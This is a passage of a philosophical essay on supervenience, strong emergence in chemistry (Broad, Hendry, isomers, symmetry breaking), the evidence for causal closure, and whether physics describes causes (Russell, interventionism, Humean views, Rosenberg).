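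One might answer that the nerve signals and the pain were each sufficient, like two bullets that hit a victim at the same moment. Loewer finds it implausible that this happens whenever anyone acts on a feeling. He also argues that such feelings would make no difference to what people do. Suppose he is standing at the refrigerator because he wanted a beer. Would he be there if he had not wanted one? On Lewis's theory, we answer by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which he lacks the desire. If desires are extra, there are two candidates:

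- His brain is exactly as it was, and the law connecting that brain state with the desire fails. He walks to the refrigerator as before.
- His brain is different as well. This requires a violation of the laws of physics, and a great many other facts then differ from ours.

The first world, where he has the same brain state but lacks the desire, is more like ours, so he would have gone to the refrigerator anyway. But if physicalism is true, that world is impossible, because nobody could have that brain state without the desire. We must then consider worlds where his brain is different, and in those he may well stay on the sofa. So the desire makes a difference only if the physical facts fix it. This argument depends on deterministic laws and on Lewis's way of ranking worlds by their similarity to ours. A dualist could object that a world where someone has that brain state without the desire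 is not so similar to ours.

In 1927 Bertrand Russell suggested a way around the dilemma. Physics describes what matter does, not what it is like in itself, so experience, or some raw material of experience, might be the inner nature of matter. Experience could then take part in physical causation without violating closure. Loewer accepts that Jackson's formula might be true in that case, but it would seem wrong to say that everything holds in virtue of the physical facts.

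The dispute matters for predicting behaviour only if closure fails. If experience has no physical effects, someone could predict every word and movement without considering it, but would not know whether anyone was suffering.

### Laws that involve chance

Loewer assumes deterministic laws for convenience and thinks a messier version of his argument works without them. If the decay of a radioactive atom is pure chance, two worlds could match in every physical fact until noon and differ a minute later because the atom decays in only one. Jackson's formula would still hold, since a complete copy of our world would include the decay. But the physical facts at noon would fix only the probabilities of what happens next.

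In the usual kind of supervenience, each lower-level state goes with exactly one higher-level state. Zhang (2025), in *What is Stochastic Supervenience?*, defines a version in which each lower-level state goes with exactly one probability distribution over higher-level states, and that distribution is the same in every world with the same laws. If every distribution gives one outcome a probability of 1, this version reduces to the usual one. Jaegwon Kim had accepted the idea in passing in 2006, provided the probabilities come from laws and are stable.

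Zhang measures how tightly the lower level constrains the higher with the ratio *I*(*B*;*A*)/*H*(*A*), where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and *I*(*B*;*A*) is the amount by which knowing the lower-level state reduces it. For example, suppose a box is equally likely to contain a stable atom or a radioactive one that has an even chance of decaying within the hour. The overall chance of a decay is one in four, so the uncertainty is about 0.81 bits. Someone who knows which atom is in the box has no uncertainty if it is stable and one bit if it is radioactive, an average of 0.5. The ratio is therefore (0.81 − 0.5)/0.81, or about 0.38. It would be 1 if the type of atom fixed the outcome and 0 if it made no difference. The ratio depends on how common each type of atom is as well as on the laws, so it would be much lower if nearly all the boxes held radioactive atoms.

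Zhang wants to separate real chance from ignorance. Chance counts as real if the outcomes remain uncertain even when we describe the lower level as finely as the laws allow. Zhang's examples include quantum measurements and neural networks that generate data. Quantum measurements pass this test on standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, because no finer description removes the uncertainty. A neural network on an ordinary computer usually fails it, because its "random" numbers come from a formula that starts from a stored number, called a seed. The output seems to vary by chance if a description leaves out the seed, but the seed and the rest of the machine's state fix a single output.

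A nonphysical experience that changed the chance of a physical event would break closure, even if the laws of physics left the outcome to chance. Suppose the physical state of a nerve cell fixes a 50% chance that it will fire. A desire that raised the chance to 60% would override the laws of physics just as much as if it had pushed the cell, and an experimenter could detect the extra firings over enough trials.

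## Whether wholes follow laws that their parts do not

If the cells of a living brain fired more often than the laws of physics predict, the brain would have a power that does not follow from the laws and arrangement of its parts. Philosophers call this *strong emergence*. In weak emergence, the behaviour does follow from the parts, but people can derive it only by simulating them. Premise (3) of the builder's inference says that the parts, their arrangement and the laws fix what a system does. If strong emergence occurs, that premise can be true only if the laws include more than those builders learn by testing parts separately.

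### Broad's silver chloride

The English philosopher C. D. Broad gave the idea its classic form by contrasting a clock with silver chloride, a white solid that darkens in light. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out how it will run from a description of its springs and wheels, using rules of mechanics learned from other objects. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, argued that nobody could work out the properties of silver chloride by studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds, so chemists had to examine a sample.

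Broad calls a property of a whole emergent if every whole with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of arrangement has it, but nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. To set aside human limits, he imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the properties of chemical compounds are emergent, even the archangel would have to observe a sample of a compound to learn them.

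Broad agreed that any whole made of silver and chlorine in the right proportions and relations will have the properties of silver chloride, without any extra ingredient. But he thought the law connecting the parts to those properties might be basic, rather than a special case of something more general. He called this a *trans-ordinal law*, because it connects things at one level of organisation with the things they make up. Once chemists know such a law, they can use it to predict the next sample. So if Broad was right, the physical facts and the full set of laws could still fix what a compound does, but its first maker could not have known one of the laws beforehand.

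Even mechanics needs a rule for combining parts. Two taps that each deliver ten litres a minute may deliver less than twenty together if they share a pipe. Similarly, people had to learn by experiment how two forces combine when they act on one object. For Broad, chemistry differed because each compound seemed to need its own rule, whereas a single rule for combining forces had worked for every arrangement anyone had tried.

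### Quantum mechanics and the decline of emergentism

Soon after Broad's book appeared, physicists found a general rule for chemistry. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together. The Schrödinger equation, which is central to the theory, applies to electrons and nuclei in any arrangement. In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble".

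The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that these advances brought down British Emergentism, the tradition that ran from John Stuart Mill to Broad. He thought the emergentists had made no philosophical mistake. There could have been "configurational" forces, which act only when particles form certain arrangements, but scientists found no sign of them.

Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history. They found no evidence that people at the time saw quantum mechanics as a threat to emergentism, and many thought it helped. Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute emergentism's decline to philosophical critics such as Stephen Pepper, who argued in 1926 that emergent properties are nothing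 new if they depend wholly on the parts, and a kind of dualism if they do not. Other critics complained that Broad had no reason to think people could know the laws of motion without experience but not the laws of chemistry. That complaint seems unfair, since Broad said that people learn both from experience.

McLaughlin can still be right about chemistry even if Hilbert and Sartenaer are right about why philosophers lost interest, and they do not contest his view of chemistry. Broad had claimed only that chemistry lacked a general law "so far as we know". He had also said he would be wrong if all atoms consisted of charged particles whose actions combined by one law, because the archangel could then deduce the chemistry without samples. Quantum mechanics largely fits that description. Broad made one exception, for the smell of ammonia. The archangel could predict what the gas does to the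 nerves of the nose, but not what it smells like. This is the problem of conscious experience again, and explaining chemical bonds does not solve it.

### One equation for two molecules

The philosopher Robin Hendry thinks that chemistry is still a live case. His example is a pair of *isomers*, which are different molecules made of the same atoms:

```
ethanol           CH3 – CH2 – O – H
dimethyl ether    CH3 – O – CH3
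```

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, boils at 78 °C, while dimethyl ether is a gas at room temperature. A molecule of either has two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons. The full Schrödinger equation for a molecule depends only on which particles it contains and how many of each, so the two substances have the same equation.

Nobody can solve the equation exactly, so chemists normally use the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. Because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly, chemists treat the nuclei as fixed at chosen positions and calculate the energy of the electrons around them. They repeat the calculation for other positions. An arrangement with less energy than all its neighbours is a stable structure.

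In *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, Hendry objects that chemists put the positions in "by hand", starting near a structure they already know from experiment. The full equation allows both ethanol and dimethyl ether, but in his view it does not determine which of them arises. He adds that the electrical forces in the equation favour no direction in space, but real molecules have definite, often lopsided shapes. Perhaps, then, the laws of physics allow several possibilities, and the molecule's structure determines what its particles do, which would be strong emergence without any broken laws. Hendry claims only that the evidence for this view is at least as good as the evidence for reduction.

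One reply is that an equation is not a complete physical description. The same laws of motion apply to fifteen billiard balls whether they are racked in a triangle or scattered over the table, and nobody thinks the triangle needs its own law. Premise (3) includes the arrangement as well as the laws. Hendry accepts that a molecule's chemical properties supervene on its quantum-mechanical ones, but Seifert (2020), in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, argues that Hendry's evidence undermines supervenience as much as reduction. If the two isomers shared every quantum-mechanical property, their structures would not supervene on those properties. If their quantum states differ, their shared equation does not show that anything is missing.

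The physicist Ross McKenzie replies that both isomers are present in the *solutions* of the equation. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) explains that the calculated energies form a landscape in which each isomer is a separate valley. Chemists choose the positions they try, but not which ones turn out to be valleys. The approximation also does not require the nuclei to stay perfectly still, since its next step describes them quantum mechanically too.

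*Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* (2018) reported, though, that chemists had no rigorous and practical definition of a molecule's structure without this approximation. In 2024 Lucas Lang and colleagues proposed such a definition and tested it on a molecule of three deuterium nuclei and two electrons. They treated nuclei and electrons alike, and the calculation gave the triangle that experiments find. McKenzie concludes that quantum theory can predict structure in practice as well as in principle.

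The result shows that chemists do not always have to put the structure in by hand. But a molecule with five particles and one stable shape is a much easier case than ethanol. *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?* (2025), a more sceptical paper, points out that Lang and colleagues themselves regard part of the problem as open, namely why some molecules exist in distinct left-handed and right-handed forms.

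Hendry's other example is water's ability to conduct electricity. In pure water, about one molecule in ten million splits into charged fragments, and charge can then pass along chains of molecules. No collection of separate, neutral water molecules could do this. A reductionist will say that the ability comes from the molecules and their interactions. Hendry replies that if we credit the parts with every power they gain by interacting, we rule out new powers in wholes before looking at any evidence. This is a fair objection to some arguments for reduction. It does not apply to Broad's test, which is whether laws learned from *other* combinations would have predicted the interaction, because the answer could be yes or no.

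### What Anderson's broken symmetry shows

Left-handed and right-handed molecules are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. They are a harder case than ethanol and dimethyl ether, because the equation gives both forms the same energy. In 1927 the physicist Friedrich Hund noticed that the state of lowest energy should therefore be an equal blend of left and right, but chemists find whole samples that contain only one form.

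Philip Anderson began *More Is Different* with ammonia, whose nitrogen atom sits above three hydrogen atoms. The molecule can turn inside out, like an umbrella, by quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross a barrier without having the energy to climb it. Ammonia's measured energy levels imply that an isolated molecule does this about 24 billion times a second. Its lowest-energy state is a blend of the two shapes. Phosphine has phosphorus in place of nitrogen and a barrier about seven times as high. According to estimates that McKenzie cites, it should turn inside out only a few hundred times a second, and nobody has observed it doing so. A large sugar molecule would take so long to turn inside out that a left-handed one in effect stays left-handed.

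Physicists call this *symmetry breaking*. The laws are symmetric between left and right, but the object is not. Anderson argued that large systems often settle into states that lack the symmetry of their laws. Someone who started from the laws alone could not tell which state a given system was in, and might never think of concepts such as handedness or crystal structure. He saw this as one obstacle to reconstructing the universe from its basic laws. But the particles in the sugar obey the same equation as those in ammonia, and no new force holds the sugar in its shape. The laws do not specify the molecule's history, such as which organism made it. Anderson's paper therefore does not support Broad. It challenges people's ability to derive the result in the builder's inference, but it does not challenge premise (3).

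It remains unclear how a blend of possible structures becomes one definite structure. Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, suggests that a newly formed molecule may be a blend of all its isomers until contact with its surroundings leaves just one, typically within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Physicists call this effect *decoherence*. McKenzie thinks that only forms with equal energy need this explanation. Sebastian Fortin and colleagues object that decoherence doesn't solve the quantum measurement problem, which is roughly the question of why a measurement has one definite result when the equation allows several. Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert answer that the puzzle about molecular structure is the same as the measurement problem. If they are right, the puzzle is a gap in the physics of single electrons as much as in chemistry,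 so it is not evidence that molecules have laws of their own.

### The evidence for causal closure

Causal closure would rule out a nonphysical mind or life force that moved matter in ways physical causes alone would not. Broad's view of silver chloride is compatible with closure, because silver and chlorine are physical causes even if they follow a special law when they combine.

The oldest argument for closure appeals to conservation laws. A ball at rest can start moving only if something else gives up energy, and a nonphysical mind, with no mass, speed or charge, seems to have none to give. Leibniz used an argument of this kind against Descartes, and Hermann von Helmholtz used one against life forces in the 1840s. If a life force could switch off a body's weight, one could lift the body without using energy, switch the weight back on and use its fall to drive a machine forever.

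This argument excludes only forces that create or destroy energy. It does not exclude a life force that stored energy and later returned it, though such a force would also have to satisfy other conservation laws. In 1978 James Cornman argued that Broad's account of how minds affect bodies could conserve energy but not momentum.

Physiologists looked for special forces more directly. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a sealed chamber and found that the heat they gave off matched the energy of the food they used to within about one per cent. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the cell's membrane. Their equations gave a speed of 18.8 metres per second for an impulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre, and they had measured 21.2. Neither result required a life force. But Hodgkin and Huxley had measured how easily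 ions cross the membrane in living nerve fibres rather than calculating it from atoms. So their success is strong evidence against a new kind of force, but weaker evidence that the impulse could have been derived from chemistry alone.

The physicist Sean Carroll makes a more general argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Suppose an unknown particle could push the electrons in a brain. In quantum field theory, the modern theory of particles and forces, an interaction that lets a particle push electrons also lets colliding electrons and positrons create that particle. Colliders would therefore have produced it, unless it interacts too weakly or is so heavy that its force would reach only a tiny distance. Sensitive laboratory measurements would have revealed any new long-range force strong enough to matter. Carroll concludes that undiscovered particles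 and forces exist but make no difference to everyday objects, including brains.

One premise of the argument is that electrons in a brain follow the same theory as electrons in a collider. A follower of Broad would deny this. But in quantum field theory, an electron responds only to the fields at its own location. If the follower were right, it would also have to respond to whether the atoms around it, some of them centimetres away, form a brain.

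### Tiehen's ectoplasm

Justin Tiehen is a physicalist, but he argues in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* that no set of physical laws implies closure. He starts with an example in which a fighter shoots down an enemy plane that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber then destroys its target. The fighter helps to cause the destruction without firing at the target or giving it any energy. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, because the fighter prevents something that would have prevented the result.

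In an imagined world with exactly our physical events and laws, a billiard ball rolls toward a pocket, but there are also two nonphysical substances. Ectoplasm is always about to stop the ball, and "prevectoplasm" always stops the ectoplasm first. The ball rolls in as usual, and energy is conserved. But the ball would have stopped if the prevectoplasm had not acted, so Tiehen counts the prevectoplasm as one of the causes of its rolling in. Closure is therefore false in that world, even though its physical facts are the same as ours.

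*The Material Mind* treats causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity such as energy, and the prevectoplasm transfers nothing to the ball, so one might object that it causes nothing. By that standard, the fighter did not help cause the target's destruction either. If causation is defined in terms of interventions, the prevectoplasm is causally important, because removing it would change where the ball goes. Someone with a complete physical description of that world could predict every movement of the ball and still be wrong about what would happen if the prevectoplasm failed.

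Nobody has any reason to believe in prevectoplasm. Tiehen grants that closure follows if we add that nothing nonphysical exists, but this assumes what physicalists set out to prove. *Explaining Causal Closure* compares closure to the claim that every event with a cause has a cause that is not a unicorn. This is true only because there are no unicorns. If there were, they would cause things, such as hoofprints in the snow. Similarly, the experiments on dogs and nerves are evidence that nothing nonphysical is at work in them, but they do not show that physics would stop such a thing from having effects if it existed.

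### What would count as evidence

To find strong emergence, scientists would need a whole whose parts and arrangement they know well. They would calculate its behaviour from laws tested on smaller or simpler systems, and find that it behaves differently. The difference should appear in every whole with that arrangement and disappear when someone rearranges the parts. They would also have to rule out mistakes, and Broad admitted that nobody can do this conclusively, because the structure could always have hidden details or the mathematics could be wrong.

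A similar comparison took place in the 1960s. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to pull a hydrogen molecule apart, and their answer differed from Gerhard Herzberg's measurement by about one part in ten thousand. Herzberg measured it again and found that the calculation was right. According to *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory*, the best calculations for small molecules now approach or even challenge the precision of experiments.

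Nobody has found a discrepancy that required a new law for the whole. But nobody can do the full calculation for a cell or a brain, so there is no prediction to compare with the measurements. Hendry concludes that neither side has the stronger case, whereas Scerri thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe in emergence. The evidence favours Scerri, because the laws of the parts have been enough wherever people could check them properly. That evidence is much stronger for hydrogen than for brains, where it depends on tests of pieces such as nerve fibres and on the assumption that the pieces follow the same laws together.

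Broad noticed that the practical difference between the theories may be small. Whichever is true, he wrote, chemists and physiologists have to work as if the things they study had emergent properties. A chemist who makes a new compound may be sure that it involves no new law and still have to test a sample to find out what it does.

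## Whether physics describes causes

Anyone who argues for or against causal closure assumes that physical events have causes. Bertrand Russell rejected that assumption in his 1912 lecture *On the Notion of Cause*. He argued that physicists had stopped looking for causes because there are none to find. He thought the law of causality was a relic that survived, "like the monarchy, only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm".

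If Russell was right, a complete physical description of a system could contain no causes. Closure would then need restating, though Haug argues in *No microphysical causation? no problem* that only one part of what physicalists mean by the completeness of physics is about causation. We would also have to ask whether the description still fixes what would happen if somebody intervened, since that is what makes a fact causally important.

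### The ticket machine and the formula

Russell attacked the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. In his example, a passenger puts a penny into a ticket machine, which usually produces a ticket, but an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out. To save the principle, we could count the absence of an earthquake, and of anything else that might interfere, as part of the cause. But then the cause is a state of the whole neighbourhood, so detailed that it will probably never occur twice. The principle is therefore false unless we describe causes in this much detail, which makes it trivial.

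Russell thought physicists had replaced causes with something better. Given the positions and velocities of the Earth and the Moon at one instant, an astronomer can use Newton's law of gravitation to calculate where they will be later or were earlier. The law does not sort these states into causes and effects. "There is merely a formula," Russell wrote. He later softened his position, and by 1927, as Ismael points out in *Causation in a Physical World*, he was describing the aim of physics as discovering "the causal skeleton of the world".

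Many philosophers of physics now hold a more moderate view, neo-Russellianism. They accept that smoking causes cancer and that physicists need causal reasoning in the laboratory, but they deny that fundamental physics describes causation. Christopher Weaver rejects the view in *Causation in Physics* (2025) but reports that it is very popular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article of the same title sets out the main arguments for neo-Russellianism.

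### Three arguments from the form of the laws

The laws of physics relate whole states of a region, not single events. Suppose someone wants to derive from the laws whether a lamp will be on one second from now. She needs the complete present state of everything within 300,000 kilometres, the distance light can travel in that time. In Newton's physics, influences can travel at any speed, so she would need the state of the whole universe. If she leaves anything out, the result no longer follows, because what she omitted might interfere. People normally think of causes as small, local events, such as a finger pressing a switch. But if a cause has to be enough to produce its effect, the finger's movement isn't a cause, because whether the lamp lights also depends on everything else in the region.

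The laws also work equally well in both directions of time. Suppose a white billiard ball rolls at 2 metres per second into a stationary red ball of the same mass. If they meet head-on and lose no energy, the white ball stops and the red ball leaves at 2 metres per second. Newton's laws let us calculate the later state from the earlier one, and the earlier from the later just as easily. A film of the collision played backwards also shows a collision that obeys the laws. The laws imply that if the white ball had arrived faster, the red ball would have left faster, and also that if the red ball had left faster, the white ball must have arrived faster. Yet we treat the white ball's motion as the cause. If someone hits one of the balls with a hammer at the moment of impact, we assume that this changes where the ball goes and not where it came from, but we can't derive that from the equations.

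Finally, the laws give no reason to single out one factor as the cause. When a short circuit starts a house fire, investigators name the short circuit as the cause. But the fire also needed oxygen and fuel, and a physicist deriving the fire from an earlier state would have to include all three and treat them alike. Neo-Russellians conclude that the investigators choose the short circuit for reasons that don't come from physics, perhaps because an electrician could have prevented it.

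John Norton, who is sympathetic to Russell, adds a dilemma. If the claim that nature obeys cause and effect rules anything out, some principle of causality should hold in every science, and nobody has found one. Determinism fails on many interpretations of quantum mechanics, and the principle that causes can't act instantly at a distance fails in Newton's theory of gravity. If the claim rules nothing out, then "cause" is an "empty honorific".

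Norton describes a case in which Newton's laws seem to allow a motion that nothing starts. A small mass rests at the top of a frictionless dome whose surface, at a distance *r* from the top, has dropped by (2/(3*g*))*r*^(3/2), where *g* is the strength of gravity. The mass's acceleration at that distance is √*r*. It can stay at *r* = 0 forever, but the laws also allow it to stay there until any time *T* and then, with nothing to set it off, slide in any direction, travelling a distance of (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 by time *t*. Defenders of determinism answer that the force near the top of this dome changes infinitely sharply with distance, and that Newtonian physics should exclude such forces.

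Even if the dome is a fair example, it shows only that some events might lack causes, not that all do. The philosopher James Woodward rejects the assumption behind Norton's dilemma that a principle must hold everywhere to be of any use. Causal concepts may work well in some parts of physics and not in others.

### Why strategies need causes

In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that Russell had overlooked people's need for causal knowledge, which they cannot do without if they are to tell effective strategies from useless ones. In Ismael's version of the argument, smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so people with bad breath get cancer more often. This correlation may follow from the laws of physics, but knowing it is not enough to work out that persuading people not to smoke prevents cancer and handing out mouthwash does not.

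Around 2000, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a precise way to represent this knowledge. Woodward turned it into a philosophical account called interventionism, which holds that causal claims are about what would happen under interventions. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a *direct cause* of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while we hold every other variable in the set fixed.

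For example, imagine a sealed box with a red lamp and a blue lamp on top. Once a minute each lamp goes on or off, and they change too close together for anyone to see which changes first. In 1,000 minutes, both are on 400 times and both are off 400 times. The red lamp is on alone 100 times, and so is the blue. So when either lamp is on, the other is on 80% of the time. At least three kinds of wiring could produce this record:

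- *Red controls blue.* A random circuit turns the red lamp on half the time. A sensor detects whether the red lamp is lit, and the box sets the blue lamp to match, with a mistake one time in five.
- *Blue controls red.* The arrangement is the same, but with the colours exchanged.
- *A hidden circuit controls both.* Neither lamp affects the other.

Watching the lamps for longer will not help. But someone can disconnect the red lamp from the box and run it from a battery, so that it stays on whatever the box does. She can then do the same with the blue lamp. The table shows how often the other lamp will be on in each case.

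| What she does | Red controls blue | Blue controls red | Hidden circuit controls both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until red happens to be on | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Switches red on herself | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Switches blue on herself | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The hidden circuit is like smoking, which causes both the bad breath and the cancer. In real experiments, people can seldom separate a variable from all of its causes, but Ismael explains that they don't need to. They can let a coin toss set the variable, because the coin's causes are unrelated to what they are studying.

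Interventionism also answers two of the neo-Russellian arguments. An interventionist cause does not have to be sufficient for its effect, so pressing a switch can be a cause of a light coming on, even though a power cut could have prevented it. The short circuit and the oxygen were both causes of the fire, since removing either would have prevented it. Which one people call *the* cause depends on their interests. Engineers who keep a chamber free of oxygen because sparks are routine there would blame a fire on the leak that let the oxygen in. But whether the fire would have happened without the oxygen does not depend on anyone's interests.

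### Where the facts about interventions come from

The wiring settles which lamp controls which, even though the record of the lamps' behaviour does not. Someone who opened the box could trace the connections and fill in the table without touching a lamp. So the example shows only that a record of behaviour leaves causal facts open, not that the physical facts do.

It is still puzzling how the laws of physics could imply what happens under an intervention. A law for the whole world separates the histories that can happen from those that cannot. If the past and the laws together made the red lamp turn off, no lawful history with that past has the lamp on at that moment. Taken literally, an intervention that turns it on breaks the laws, so the laws don't settle what would follow.

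Ismael solves this by starting from the laws of the components. The sensor responds the same way to red light whatever produced the light, and engineers can learn how it responds by testing it on a bench. From the laws for each component and the way the components connect, we can work out what would happen if someone controlled one component from outside. Ismael thinks this follows standard practice in physics, and that considering only a physical theory's law for the whole world distorts the theory. The method assumes that components follow the same laws inside the box as on the bench, which Broad denied for silver and chlorine. Ismael also admits that it fails for some very simple imaginary worlds, where the laws of the parts cannot be worked out from the overall law.

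The argument from the two directions of time needs a different answer, since nobody can change a ball's earlier path by hitting it now. A few laws of particle physics distinguish past from future, but the difference shows up in rare processes and seems irrelevant to billiards. In an account that Ismael describes, the philosopher David Albert explains the direction of causation by how the universe began. Albert adds two assumptions to Newton's laws. One is that the universe started in a state of very low entropy, roughly a highly ordered one. The other is a rule for how probable each detailed arrangement of particles is, given what we can see on a large scale.

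A film of two colliding balls looks normal in reverse, but a film of the opening shot in a game of pool does not. In reverse, fifteen scattered balls roll together and come to rest in a triangle. Newton's laws allow this, but only if the balls' speeds and directions match with extreme precision. Albert's assumptions make such coincidences overwhelmingly improbable at the start of a process, though they are normal at the end of one, when the scattered balls still carry traces of the triangle. Philosophers have not worked out every step from there to the direction of causation. But if the account is broadly correct, that direction depends on a physical fact about the past that is not a law. A complete physical description includes states as well as laws, so it would include the direction too.

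### Whether physicists need causes

Neo-Russellians can accept all of this and still say that causes belong to medicine, engineering and everyday life rather than to fundamental physics. The discovery of gravitational waves, announced in 2016, makes that harder to believe. Two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart had recorded nearly the same vibration within seven milliseconds of each other, and physicists concluded that two black holes had collided over a billion light-years away. To derive the collision from Einstein's equations alone, they would have needed the complete state of a region more than a billion light-years across, but they had only two short signals. They reasoned instead that such a close match would be very unlikely unless one event had caused both signals.

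The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this kind of reasoning as essential to physics, and gives the principle behind it in terms of probabilities. If A and B occur together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause C that accounts for the match:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Once we know that C occurred, learning that A occurred makes B no more likely. The principle assumes that the starting conditions of separate processes are independent, and this assumption is not a law.

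Weaver goes further and argues that causation is an indispensable part of what some of our best fundamental theories describe, including electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. He appeals to the success of experimental physics, particularly the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a material. Physicists use this effect with X-rays to identify what a sample contains. Removing one of a carbon atom's innermost electrons takes about 285 electronvolts, so an X-ray photon of 1,487 electronvolts knocks it out with about 1,200 electronvolts of kinetic energy. Detecting electrons with that energy is good evidence that the sample contains carbon.

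The equation relating these energies would hold equally well if electrons were falling into the atoms and producing the X-rays. To conclude that the sample contains carbon, the physicist has to believe that the X-rays drove the electrons out of it, which she can test by switching the X-rays off. So she needs causal knowledge to connect her theory with her readings. But neo-Russellians already grant this. Refuting them also requires showing that causation is part of what the theory describes, not just part of how people use it. Still, it is awkward for neo-Russellians to separate what the theory describes from how people use it, because the evidence for the equation comes from experiments that people understand causally.

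### What makes causal claims true

Suppose it is true that the red lamp's going on made the blue lamp go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views about what makes such a claim true:

1. It is a physical fact.
2. It is not itself a physical fact, but the physical facts fix it.
3. It is a further, nonphysical fact that the physical facts do not fix.

*Humeans*, named after the philosopher David Hume, usually say that more basic facts fix causal facts. David Lewis pictured the world as a mosaic of local qualities, such as a charge here and a mass there, in which nothing in one place necessitates anything in another. On this view, laws are accurate summaries of patterns in the mosaic. Causal claims are true because of the mosaic and its patterns, so two worlds with the same mosaic cannot differ in what causes what.

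*Non-Humeans* think there is more to the world than the mosaic. Tim Maudlin holds that the laws of nature are basic and produce later states from earlier ones. Others, including Cartwright and Alexander Bird, hold that objects have basic powers, so that part of having a charge is being able to push and pull other charges.

An empty grid in the Game of Life shows what Humeans and non-Humeans disagree about. Under Conway's rule, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A different rule could require exactly four. On a grid that is always empty, both rules give the same history, because no cell ever has a live neighbour. A non-Humean can say that there are two possible worlds, one for each rule, and that three live cells would have produced different results in each. A Humean replies that nothing in the empty history could make one rule true rather than the other.

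Non-Humeans need not believe in nonphysical facts. Physicists attribute laws and charges to the world, so Maudlin's laws and Bird's powers could count as physical even though they are more than a pattern of events. Weaver, who denies that noncausal physical facts determine the causal ones, in effect counts causal facts as physical. The dispute makes little difference to the builder's inference, since premise (3) includes the laws as well as the parts and their arrangement. Humeans and most of their opponents can therefore agree that everything in the premise together fixes what would happen under any intervention.

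### Gregg Rosenberg's argument for further facts

Gregg Rosenberg, who is not the Alex Rosenberg who thinks that particles fix all the facts, argues that physics leaves some causal facts out. He first made the case in *A Place for Consciousness* (1997), a dissertation, and published a book with the same title in 2004. As hypnagogue, in *Chapter 11*, an online guide to the book, summarises it, the argument is:

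1. The facts about which lawful patterns hold do not settle all the facts about causal structure.
2. Physics describes only the lawful patterns.
3. Therefore, there are causal facts beyond the physical facts.

Rosenberg uses "causal structure" to mean the connections that allow things to limit one another's states. In his view, for one charge to affect another, the two also need a connection through which one can be open to the other's influence. He calls such connections *receptive*. McKitrick (2006) reports in *Rosenberg on Causation* that Rosenberg compares them to the plastic rings that hold a six-pack of cans together.

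Rosenberg supports the claim that physics describes only lawful patterns by imagining a theory that describes every regularity in how charges, masses and similar properties vary together. This theory would predict every instrument reading. A second theory that added the receptive connections would be more complicated but would predict nothing new, so physicists would have no reason to adopt it.

Rosenberg's own example of a pattern that does not settle the causal structure is complicated, so hypnagogue substitutes a simpler toy world. It contains a single charge that is plus or minus at each moment and always changes to the opposite at the next. Assume that time in this world has no beginning. Here are two structures that would produce the pattern:

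- *Pairs.* Each moment connects with the next. The causal law is that the later charge in a pair is the opposite of the earlier one.
- *Threes.* Each moment connects with the next two, so that the groups overlap. The causal law is that the last charge in a group is the opposite of the middle one, whatever the first is.

In both cases every charge must be the opposite of the one before, so the same two histories are possible, one with plus at the odd moments and minus at the even ones, and the other with the reverse. But only the second structure directly connects a charge with the charge two moments later. If such connections are real, the two cases are different worlds with the same physics.

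The threes are simpler than hypnagogue's rival structure, which allows only one of the two histories and so doesn't quite match the pairs. Rosenberg's own example is the Game of Life. In one structure, a cell's eight neighbours form one group, the cell and its immediate past form another, and a larger group joins the two. A second structure groups the cells differently and needs more awkward causal laws. If all nine cells belonged to a single basic group, describing what happens would take 81 laws. Every version gives Conway's rule exactly, so a glider travels the same way in all of them.

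### Whether the hidden connections matter

Suppose a visitor to the world of the single charge sets it to minus at moment 3, when it would have been plus:

```
moment                1   2   3   4   5   6
left alone            +   -   +   -   +   -
set to minus at 3     +   -   -   +   -   +
```

If the charges connect in pairs, the charge at moment 4 must be the opposite of the one at moment 3, so it becomes plus, and the alternation continues from there. If they connect in threes, the same thing happens, because the charge at moment 2 belongs to the group but makes no difference to the result. The two structures also give the same result for every other intervention on the charge. If someone could rewire the world from pairs to threes, every charge would stay as it was, so the difference between the structures isn't causally important.

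Rosenberg could choose rival structures that would produce different results under some intervention, as the wirings of the two lamps do. That difference would be causally important. But if people could carry out the intervention, they would learn from the result which structure was real, and physicists would have a reason to include it in their theories. His argument that physics omits the connections depends on those connections having no experimental consequences.

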